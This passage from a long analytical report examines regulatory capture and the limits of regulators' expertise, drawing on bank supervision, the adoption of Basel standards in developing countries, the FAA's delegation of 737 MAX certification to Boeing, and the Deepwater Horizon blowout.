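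These results fit the idea that firms pay for expertise, since a firm that had bought protection from its regulator would presumably take more risk. But a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire a former regulator as part of that plan, in which case the hire did not cause the change. The rise in the share price could reflect the person's contacts as well as their knowledge. Above all, the quid pro quo account is about how officials behave before they leave the regulator, and the firm's later risk is only indirect evidence of that.

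Zheng's *The revolving door* finds that the growing research on moves between regulators and industry is either inconclusive about capture or points to stricter regulation. One explanation researchers offer for the stricter regulation is that officials act aggressively to show prospective employers how capable they are. The moves can do harm even if they don't make officials lenient. Brezis and Cariolle studied 20 large American banks and found that the five biggest were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", which gives those banks influence that their smaller rivals lack.

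### Jobs, sympathy and arguments nobody follows

The revolving-door studies test only material capture, in which firms influence officials through jobs and money. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in ProMarket). He and his followers focused on bribes, political donations and promises of later jobs.

Cultural capture can happen without payment, because officials may adopt bankers' views when they identify with them or defer to their status. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over the late fees on her credit card. During the case, the OCC, Citibank's main regulator, proposed a rule that supported the bank's position. An official might back such a rule in the hope of a job, out of sympathy with bankers, or after an honest reading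 of the law. Because the rule would look the same in each case, cultural capture is very hard to prove.

Officials can also give way because they do not understand what a bank is telling them. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models this mathematically. In the model, banks look for arguments against tighter regulation, and weak banks, which the regulator most wants to restrain, have more difficulty finding them. But a sophisticated bank can produce an argument too complex for the official to follow. Admitting this would damage the official's reputation, so the official accepts the argument and the weak bank escapes tighter regulation. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors may have done something similar when they accepted that its liquidity shortfall was merely "operational", although they could equally have understood the claim and believed it. The model shows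 that rational officials can behave this way, but it does not measure how often they do.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* that the more complex an industry is, the more its regulator depends on the industry for knowledge. Even an official who doesn't want a job in banking, feels no sympathy for bankers and readily admits to being confused may have nobody else to ask. The answer will usually come from someone whose employer benefits from a particular reply. Breaking up the largest banks, as some reformers wanted after the 2008 crisis, might have reduced this dependence by making banks simpler, without any change at the regulator.

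More skilled staff could follow the industry's arguments and check the facts themselves, which would help against capture through sophistication and dependence. They would do little about material capture, and might make cultural capture worse if they came from the industry. A rule against regulators taking bank jobs addresses only material capture.

### Two examiners for one bank

State and federal officials took turns examining the same banks under the same rules, and neither could choose the easier cases. This gave Agarwal and colleagues an unusually good opportunity to look for capture. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an early draft of their study covered state-chartered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, each examined every 12 or 18 months.

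*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans when federal examiners came. The banks that state examiners treated most leniently compared with federal examiners were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the federal examiners were not merely too cautious.

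Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) listed capture by the industry among the factors that could explain some of the differences between states. In their April 2013 draft, however, they found no support for what they called the corruption hypothesis, which includes leniency in the hope of a bank job. They instead attributed the gap to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money between the two kinds of agency.

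Whether concern for the local economy counts as capture depends on the official's reasons. A state examiner who spares a bank because its closure would leave a town without credit may be serving the public, even if the decision also suits the bank. The later failures suggest that such leniency was often a mistake, but misjudging the public interest is a different problem from favouritism. The study found no link between the number of examiners and leniency, so the difference in resources can't be only headcount, and skill is a plausible part of it.

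### Ten engineers from the industry

Suppose an agency reviews 20 of the 100 products on the market each year, and its generalist staff spot one in four breaches in the products they review. The chance of catching a given breach is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. The agency then hires ten engineers from the firms it oversees. They take over the reviews at the same pace and spot three in four breaches, which raises the chance to 15%.

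The engineers may also be lenient. If b is the share of breaches that they notice but excuse, the chance that the agency finds and penalises a breach becomes

(k/N) × d × (1 − b).

On these invented numbers, the agency does worse than it did with its generalists only if b exceeds two-thirds, meaning that the engineers excuse more than two of every three breaches they find. A regulator that starts with little skill can lose some independence and still benefit from hiring them, while one that already has good staff has less to gain.

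The average can be misleading, however, because the engineers might be strict with every firm except the one that could rehire them, and that firm might make the most dangerous product. They may also persuade colleagues to interpret the standard as the industry does, which would affect reviews they don't work on. The agency could prevent some of this by keeping engineers away from their former employers' products, but those are the products they know best. If they spot only half the breaches at other firms, the overall chance of spotting a breach falls from 15% to 10%, still twice the original figure.

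Hiring engineers from industry would reduce some kinds of capture and increase others. The engineers could tell a good technical argument from an empty one, so the agency would depend less on what firms chose to tell it. But they would also have friends at those firms and share the industry's idea of what is normal. Material capture would depend mostly on whether they kept shares in their old employer and whether they expected to return.

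The gain in skill may not last. If the engineers left as quickly as the people who entered American bank regulation in 2008, three or four of the ten would be gone within three years. The knowledge of those who stayed would become outdated as the firms changed their technology. An agency that trained its generalists in the meantime would keep more of the benefit than one that only handed the reviews to the engineers.

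The banking evidence is more reassuring about regulators who leave for the industry than about those who come from it. Lucca and colleagues counted moves in both directions, but they did not compare the decisions of former bankers with those of other examiners.

### Rotation, waiting periods and comparisons between banks

Much of what is publicly known about safeguards at American bank regulators comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its reviews compare an agency's policies with a framework of what such policies should achieve. They can show that a safeguard is missing or poorly designed, but not whether it changes what examiners find.

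GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019) describes several safeguards the OCC already had in place. The agency moved the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years, had staff from outside the examination review the findings before the bank received them, and required officials with a financial conflict of interest to withdraw.

The gaps were mostly in the OCC's records. Examiners did not have to write down important conversations with bankers, even though these could affect whether the OCC took action. They also had to delete drafts of key documents, according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*. Without the drafts, a later reviewer would struggle to tell whether a criticism had been dropped after a meeting with the bank. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO also reported that the OCC had no policy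 to check for conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team. GAO made nine recommendations over the OCC's objections, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019).

Rotation limits how long an examiner has to grow close to a bank, and GAO has urged the FDIC to require it, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The closest evidence comes from the alternating examinations, where a change of examiner often changed the rating. But those examiners came from agencies with different resources and priorities, so the result may not apply to a new examiner from the same office. Rotation also takes away an examiner who knows the bank, and a new lead examiner may need a year or more to learn how a large bank works. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks took more risk after their regulator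 closed the local field office.

Keeping examiners at a distance from bankers has a similar drawback. The OCC once planned to move its examiners out of the large banks' offices, but its head cancelled the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they can work for a firm they have overseen. Lucca and colleagues describe, but do not test, an American federal rule that makes officials wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised. A longer wait makes a future job a weaker reward for leniency, but it also makes the agency a less attractive place to start a career. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted a lifetime ban. Amit Seru, one of Lucca's co-authors, disagreed with her in PBS's *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street* (2014). He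 and his colleagues warn that tighter limits could worsen retention unless agencies also improve the job.

Agencies also need to know where their former staff now work. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for recording departing examiners' next jobs (RegReport, *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’ related to documentation*, 2020). Such a record would help the FDIC decide whose old work to check for signs of favouritism.

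In a cross-firm review, the same team examines several banks. RegReport (2017) notes that the Federal Reserve's programme for the largest banks draws staff from its Board in Washington and four of its regional banks, so no local office judges a bank alone. These reviews have the best evidence behind them, although the evidence concerns errors in general more than capture. Researchers found the bias in the German risk models only by comparing banks, and the ECB's inspectors used comparisons to make their findings consistent. An examiner who has seen how nine banks handle a problem also finds it easier to question a tenth bank's explanation. Comparisons help much less when all the banks make the same mistake.

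## Countries that adopt banking standards they cannot fully apply

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States and the euro area, where officials struggled to check compliance with rules that their own governments had helped to write. Regulators in many poorer countries have adopted the same rules, though they had no say in writing them and have fewer people to apply them.

### A committee without legal powers

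The Basel Committee consists of 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) notes that only two of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, India and Indonesia, are represented.

*Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Basel Committee cannot legally enforce its standards. It relies on its members' commitment and on peer pressure, such as reviews of how promptly and consistently they adopt Basel III. Countries outside the Committee have made no such commitment, yet more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted at least some of its standards.

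Besides its rules on capital and liquidity, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes 29 Core Principles, which describe the powers, staff and methods a bank supervisor needs and what it should demand of banks. The foreword to *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* calls them "the de facto minimum standard" and describes them as applicable in every country. A country can generally meet them without adopting Basel III.

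In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, advised countries with few supervisors or little international banking to concentrate on the Core Principles first. Many went further. Jones divides Basel II, Basel III and an interim revision between them into 22 components and finds that, of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries, 19 had adopted none by 2015, 21 had adopted one to nine, and five had adopted ten to 13. Some of these regulators were applying the new rules to all their commercial banks, while many Basel Committee members applied the full set only to their largest.

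### Adopting a rule and applying it

A country adopts a standard by writing it into domestic law, regulation or guidance. It complies when the authorities enforce those rules and banks change their behaviour. Adoption is fairly easy to measure, because a researcher can compare the domestic rules with the standard, but compliance is much harder to judge.

Suppose a central bank requires lenders to set money aside against any loan that is 90 days overdue. Three years later, the banks still report almost no overdue loans, because they lend struggling borrowers the money for their next instalment. The reported figures can't show why the examiners haven't stopped this. They may have noticed and kept quiet because a minister's family owns one of the banks, they may never have had time to open the loan files, or they may have read the files without recognising the practice.

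Political scientists call it "mock compliance" when a government formally adopts a standard but deliberately does not enforce it. In *Governing Finance*, Walter (2008) studied mock compliance in East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. The international financial community blamed the crisis on poor financial governance in the region. The G7 asked specialised bodies to write standards of good practice and assigned the IMF and the World Bank to spread them. Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand came under intense pressure to adopt these standards.

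Walter found varying degrees of mock compliance in all four countries. Real compliance would have been very costly for private firms and politically difficult for governments, partly because the crisis was so deep and partly because families owned many of the firms. A rule on overdue loans costs most when many borrowers have stopped paying, and controlling families have the most to lose from rules that make them disclose their dealings. Outside pressure can also widen the gap between adoption and compliance, since foreign officials and investors can read a new regulation but can't easily watch an inspection.

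### Why regulators adopt rules that may not suit them

Three days after international sanctions were lifted in January 2016, the governor of Iran's central bank said he would move quickly to implement the latest Basel standards. He wanted to reassure foreign companies that Iranian banks were sound. Jones and her co-authors found similar motives in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts for case studies of ten countries and a West African monetary union of eight other countries. Concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards.

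The table sets out the incentives they identified.

| | Reasons to adopt | Reasons to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | To attract foreign capital or build an international financial centre | To keep directing credit, whether for development or to benefit allies |
| Regulators | To keep up with foreign colleagues, and sometimes to follow IMF or World Bank advice | Doubts that complex rules suit local banks |
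| Banks | To reassure foreign regulators before expanding abroad | The cost of compliance, especially for small, weak banks |

Foreign banks mattered less than the researchers had expected. They usually adapted to local conditions and took much the same position as domestic banks, instead of lobbying for complex rules that would burden their local competitors. Politicians and regulators, rather than banks, drove most decisions.

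Of the eleven cases, only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had adopted any part of Basel II or III in 2015. By January 2019 every case except Ethiopia had adopted at least three components, and Rwanda had gone from none to ten. These counts are weak evidence of enforcement. Angola had adopted five components, but the book's chapter on the country treats it as a case of mock compliance. A low count also doesn't reveal a regulator's motives, because an official who doubts that a rule is workable and a politician who wants cheap loans for his friends may both oppose it.

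### What assessors find when they visit

The IMF, often with the World Bank, assesses countries against the Core Principles. The assessors examine how supervisors work as well as what the law requires, and give each principle one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. Their reports are therefore better evidence of enforcement than a count of adopted rules. However, assessments are voluntary, so the countries assessed are not a random sample.

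*Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 assessments completed between 2012 and June 2023. Countries had made steady progress in adopting rules on capital and liquidity but much slower progress in supervision. They did worst on Principle 2, which covers supervisors' independence, accountability, resources and legal protection.

| Weakness | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
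| Supervisor lacks the required independence | "Vast majority" |
| Too little data from banks, or data of poor quality | Nearly two-thirds |
| Unclear mandate, or one that adds development goals | About half |
| Significant weaknesses in the framework for corrective action | About a third |
| Slow corrective action | A fifth |
| No legal protection for staff, or serious gaps in it | Nearly a fifth |

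The figures on independence and mandates come from Dordevic and colleagues, who analysed 47 assessments completed between 2012 and 2019. The other figures come from the 2023 review, in which Adrian and colleagues updated the grades but did not repeat the earlier analysis of the assessors' comments. The detailed shares therefore best describe the period up to 2019.

Assessors frequently reported that supervisors had too few staff and lacked necessary skills. High turnover and new responsibilities caused some of the shortages. Others arose because politicians controlled the supervisor's budget, even in some countries where the banks paid for supervision through fees. A supervisor that cannot set its own pay has little chance of hiring people whom banks also want, so a lack of independence can leave it short of expertise.

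The shares overstate the problem in some respects. Assessors write their comments to explain what a country should improve, and some of the weaknesses they list are too minor to prevent a good grade. In Australia, for instance, they objected to a minister's power to direct the supervisor's policies, although no minister had ever used it.

Rich countries also fall short. An ECB occasional paper (2025) draws on the same 60 assessments and identifies on-site inspection as the second-largest weakness in supervisory technique in advanced economies. It attributes this partly to limited resources and infrequent inspections of smaller banks.

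### Switzerland before the fall of Credit Suisse

Switzerland is a wealthy member of the Basel Committee, and its capital requirements were stricter than the international minimum. But in 2014, IMF assessors judged that its supervisor had too few resources for its tasks and rated the country materially non-compliant with Principle 2.

The supervisor relied on external auditors for some of its work, and in many cases those auditors were also responsible for validating the banks' risk models. In a second review, in 2019, the IMF urged the Swiss authorities to depend less on auditors because of possible conflicts of interest. It also found that the supervisor could not stop a bank from paying out capital to shareholders when it missed some capital thresholds or failed to correct weaknesses in its governance.

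The models made the strict requirements less demanding than they looked. Adrian and colleagues report that risk-weighted assets at the country's globally important banks were only about 30% of total assets, which was low for banks of that kind. A low figure can be legitimate if the assets are safe, but someone independent has to check that they are.

In March 2023 depositors lost confidence in Credit Suisse, and the authorities arranged its sale to UBS. The bank still had strong capital and liquidity reserves, but years of damage to its reputation had left it vulnerable, so its models and a shortage of supervisors can't fully explain its failure. The grade was also nine years old by then. But the case shows that a country can adopt demanding rules, and even exceed them, while its supervisor depends on others to check the most important numbers.

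### Whether better grades mean sounder banks

Studies of the Core Principles usually measure a bank's soundness with a Z-score:

Z = (R + E) / s.

R is the bank's average return on its assets, E is its equity as a percentage of assets, and s is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how much the return varies from year to year. A bank with a return of 1%, equity of 9% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of 5. Its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank.

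Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, compared the soundness scores of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries with those countries' grades for compliance with the Basel Core Principles. They found no robust relationship, either for the overall grade or for its individual parts. Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel (2008), in *Banking on the Principles*, had reported that banks had better Moody's ratings in countries that complied more fully with the principles on providing information, and suggested that countries might give those principles priority. The larger 2011 study did not confirm that result.

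Dordevic and colleagues found a more favourable result using later assessments and 8,590 banks in 26 countries. A grade one step higher on Principle 1, which covers a supervisor's mandate and powers, was associated with a 93% higher Z-score. For Principle 2, the difference was 100%. It is implausible that supervision alone produced effects this large. To double its Z-score, the bank in the example would have to halve the variation in its returns or raise its equity from 9% to 19% of assets. Although the study included thousands of banks, it had only 26 countries' grades to compare, and countries with good supervisors tend to have other advantages.

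The relationship was considerably weaker for very large banks and for foreign-owned ones. One would expect this if large banks outmatch even supervisors with good grades, and if a foreign bank's safety depends mostly on the supervisor in its home country.

The absence of a correlation in the larger study does not show that supervision is useless. A World Bank blog post on the findings lists three other possibilities: accounts and market prices may measure soundness badly, the assessments may be poor or hard to compare across countries, and the grades may be too coarse. Random errors in the grades would hide part of any real effect. In a simple comparison,

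measured effect = true effect × share of the variation in grades that is real.

If half the variation came from differences between assessors, the study would find only half the true effect and might not distinguish it from zero.

Other problems can bias the result in either direction. A country may reform its supervision after a crisis and receive better grades while its banks are still weak. Assessors also adjust their expectations to the complexity of the banking system, so the same grade may require far more capacity in one country than in another. They judge a country outside the Basel Committee against Basel III only if that country has chosen to adopt it, so regulators that adopt the standard face a harder test.

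Gambini, Darbar and Arnone (2007) found in *Banking Supervision* that more transparent supervisors were also more effective, but both measures came from assessments, so the study compared grades with other grades.

### Choosing rules that a small staff can check

A country may do better at making its banks hold enough capital if it adopts fewer of the Basel rules, although partial adoption is by definition a failure if the aim is to apply them all.

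A hypothetical regulator has 12 examiners and supervises 20 banks. Each examiner can spend 40 weeks a year on inspections, so the agency has 480 weeks in total. If checking a bank's capital under fixed risk weights takes 24 weeks of examiner time, the staff can check all 20 banks every year. If the regulator then adopts the Basel rules that let banks use internal models, and a proper check of a bank that switches takes 96 weeks, the staff can check only five such banks a year. If all 20 switch, each goes four years between checks, and the examiners may still miss errors that only a statistician would notice.

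Regulators outside the Basel Committee often avoid adopting standards they cannot fully apply. According to the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and developing countries*, they are more likely to adopt the simpler approaches in Basel II than those that rely on banks' own models. Dordevic and colleagues find that nearly all the non-members that adopt key parts of Basel III adapt them to local conditions, for example by simplifying a rule without making it less strict. The Bahamas simplified the definition of capital for all its banks and set a minimum above the international one.

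Complexity is usually a bigger obstacle for these countries than strictness. Jones notes that many already required more capital than the Basel minimum. She cites Haldane's estimate that calculating a large bank's requirement under Basel II can easily take more than 200 million steps, whereas a competent clerk could work out the Basel I figure on the back of an envelope.

These examples show that partial adoption is not always a failure of regulation, but they don't prove that simpler rules made banks safer. The Bahamas' choice shows only that a simpler rule can also be stricter on paper. Some countries may also leave out rules they need. About half of the countries in the IMF's 2021 analysis had weaknesses in their capital rules, such as failing to cover some risks, though most of these weaknesses were not serious enough for a failing grade. IMF staff therefore advise countries to simplify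 a standard only for clear reasons, without lowering the amount of capital it requires, and to move closer to the full standards as their banks become more complex.

The Basel Committee has since added a simple rule, the leverage ratio, to its minimum standards for all countries. According to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2024), countries that have not adopted Basel III will now have to introduce a leverage ratio to comply with the principle on capital. Even a small agency can check this ratio, provided that banks value their assets honestly.

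## Letting firms certify themselves in aviation and offshore drilling

A regulator without the specialists to check compliance with a complicated rule can simplify the rule, as the Bahamas did with its definition of bank capital, or delegate the checks to the regulated firm or its employees, who act on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated work to the aircraft industry for more than 50 years, and most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate.

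Regulators let firms certify their own work mainly because they have too few specialists. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work, and they would still know each design less well than the people who drew it. If the agency can identify the riskiest questions, delegation lets it save its few experts for them.

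### How an aircraft gets its certificates

American law requires the manufacturer to show that an aircraft complies with the regulations and the FAA to find that it does. In practice, the manufacturer's own employees make most of the findings. The process, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail, runs roughly as follows:

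1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the regulations. If the aircraft is a new version of an old one, the manufacturer can apply to amend the existing certificate, and parts that the changes do not affect may stay under older rules.
2. The manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will show compliance. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate.
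3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. For a delegated item, a designee, who is another employee of the manufacturer, reviews the results and makes the finding on the FAA's behalf. For the rest, FAA engineers decide.
5. The FAA reviews the designees' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the type certificate.
6. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate this step too.

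The FAA used to appoint designees individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises companies instead. Experienced companies such as Boeing appoint and manage their own designees. The FAA meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

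The new system spared the FAA many enquiries from individual designees, but it put Boeing's managers between the designees and the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that designees first had to try to solve problems inside the company. Designees could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and afterwards had to summarise the conversation for Boeing's ODA unit.

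### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep its handling within the rules. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push it down. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing down the nose of a MAX soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, the first in Indonesia and the second in Ethiopia, killing a total of 346 people.

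Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, so Boeing extended the system to low speeds. MCAS could then activate in much more ordinary flying conditions.

Some FAA staff knew about this change. The agency's test pilots learned of it in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its significance, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*. But Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents, and it spread the description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revised from those for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design. Important assumptions behind the analysis, such as that pilots would react within four seconds if the tail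 surface moved on its own, stayed in Boeing's internal files. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs was not fully aware of the system either. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. These included the plans for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then handed them over to Boeing. It relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a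 version of it.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500 people, or 33 for every FAA official. Delegation is meant to reduce the number of staff the agency needs, so this ratio alone does not prove a shortage. But the engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated, and the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although the safety of MCAS depended on how pilots would respond when it went wrong.

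### Three inquiries

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft. The rule worked for separate changes but did not require anyone to examine how all the changes interacted. The reviewers thought extensive delegation did not in itself compromise safety if the agency stayed closely involved, but the FAA had not done so, possibly in part because it lacked staff. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They had seen the documents, but nobody can test that judgement.

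In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and blamed excessive delegation and regulatory capture. It cited two cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, one about the MAX's rudder cables and the other about lightning protection on the 787. More engineers would not have helped in either case, because the agency already had the expertise to see a problem. The committee also cited a November 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the company's designees said they had experienced "undue pressure". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The other two inquiries also found signs of pressure on designees, though neither described its findings as capture.

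The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it criticised guidance that did not deal adequately with new technology in old models, and found that Boeing's structure did not give its designees enough independence. It had warned in 2015 that the FAA's checks on designees often picked up minor matters such as paperwork errors. A month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

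If everyone followed the process, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented the crashes, because the standard itself allowed a dangerous aircraft to comply. Better-informed officials might still have made a difference, because they could have questioned Boeing's assumptions about pilots before accepting them.

Earlier penalties had also given Boeing little reason to change. In 2015 it paid $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations, and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The House committee compares this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred.

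### Boeing's powers since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say over whom a company appoints as a designee. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also authorised money to recruit engineers and human-factors specialists. These measures address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they took time to put into practice. In February 2021 the inspector general made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all but set deadlines as late as the end of 2025. The official summary lists two as still open, including the update to the rule for changed aircraft.

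The next serious failure was in production. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing factory workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits as a contributing factor.

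The FAA, not Boeing, had certified that aircraft as airworthy. The agency had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors signed every one. They did not discover that bolts were missing, because cabin panels covered the area by the end of production. To find the problem, an inspector would have had to see the work earlier or notice that the factory had no record of the repair.

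FAA officials had tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and that the case for the 787, for which Boeing had lost the same power in 2022, rested on only three inspections. The plan stopped after the door-plug failure.

The FAA later made a more careful comparison. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that over eight months Boeing's inspections and the agency's produced "comparable production quality findings". On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power to issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both models. Its broader ODA, which it had never lost, runs for three years from May 2025.

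Alternating weeks gave a much fairer test than three inspections, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results and had a strong reason to be thorough. Similar findings could also mean that both groups missed the same hidden defects. The FAA argues that its inspectors will now have more time to look for problems earlier in production, when they would have had the best chance of finding the missing bolts. Whether the change improves safety depends on whether the agency uses the time that way.

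### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. In August 2018, two months before the first MAX crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines carried hundreds of millions of people a year and had one passenger death.

Invented numbers show why delegation can work even with imperfect designees. If r is the share of flaws that designees find and report, and (k/N) × d is, as before, the regulator's own chance of catching a flaw, the share that somebody catches is

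r + (1 − r) × (k/N) × d.

Suppose the regulator alone would catch 10% of all flaws. If designees report 90%, the two together catch 91%. If pressure from managers cuts the share that designees report to 50%, the combined total falls to 55%, which is still far better than 10%. But to get back to 91%, the regulator would have to catch 82% of the flaws that the designees missed or kept quiet about.

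The formula assumes that the regulator chooses independently what to re-examine, but the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were significant. When a firm overlooks a danger or plays it down, a regulator that follows the firm's guidance is unlikely to re-examine it, so the formula's second term is close to zero for the flaws that the designees missed.

The safety record is also weaker evidence for delegation than it appears. Flying became safer for many reasons, including better engines and pilot training, and much of the 20-year improvement came before the ODA system was fully in place in 2009. The American figures leave out the 346 people who died in the MAX crashes, because they were flying with foreign airlines. Worldwide, the five-year average was still only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

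The more recent American safety record is not as good. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision is weak evidence about delegation to Boeing, since another manufacturer built the airliner and the collision was not a certification failure. The door plug failure is more relevant, but the FAA was already watching the factory closely and federal inspectors had signed for the aircraft. Aviation therefore does not allow a clear comparison between delegation and direct inspection. It does show that a system in which manufacturers make most of the findings can be very safe for long periods, and that a long good record can make an agency complacent, as the House committee thought it had.

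### When the industry writes the standard

US officials regulating offshore oil drilling relied on the industry at an earlier stage, when they decided what the rules should require. On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the largest accidental marine oil spill in history. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was part of the Interior Department and also collected the government's oil and gas revenue.

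*Deep Water*, the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), described how the agency had fallen behind. Its budget reached a low point in 1996, just as companies were expanding into deep water, where wells are harder to control. By about 2000, deepwater wells were producing more of the Gulf's oil than shallow-water ones. The agency therefore had more to check and more difficult technology to understand, without a matching increase in funding.

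An Interior Department safety board reported in September 2010 that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with five for 23 on the Pacific coast. Almost half of the inspectors the board surveyed thought they had not received enough training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they had come to inspect.

The agency also based many of its rules on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that lobbies for the industry. The institute's members understood drilling better than officials did, so their advice was valuable. But the commission found that the institute tended to set standards that almost all its members could accept. In the early 1990s the agency considered requiring companies to run a safety management programme. The institute wrote a voluntary version instead,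 and the government made such programmes mandatory only after the disaster.

Shortly before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test whose results should have made clear that the well was not sealed. Neither federal regulations nor the industry's written standards required the test or explained how to interpret it, so even a well-trained inspector on the rig would have had no violation to cite. An agency with its own drilling engineers might have noticed this gap years earlier.

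The commission put most of the immediate blame on poor management at BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, so a shortage of inspectors alone does not explain the blowout. The commission still recommended a more independent safety agency with better-trained staff and funding from industry fees.

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

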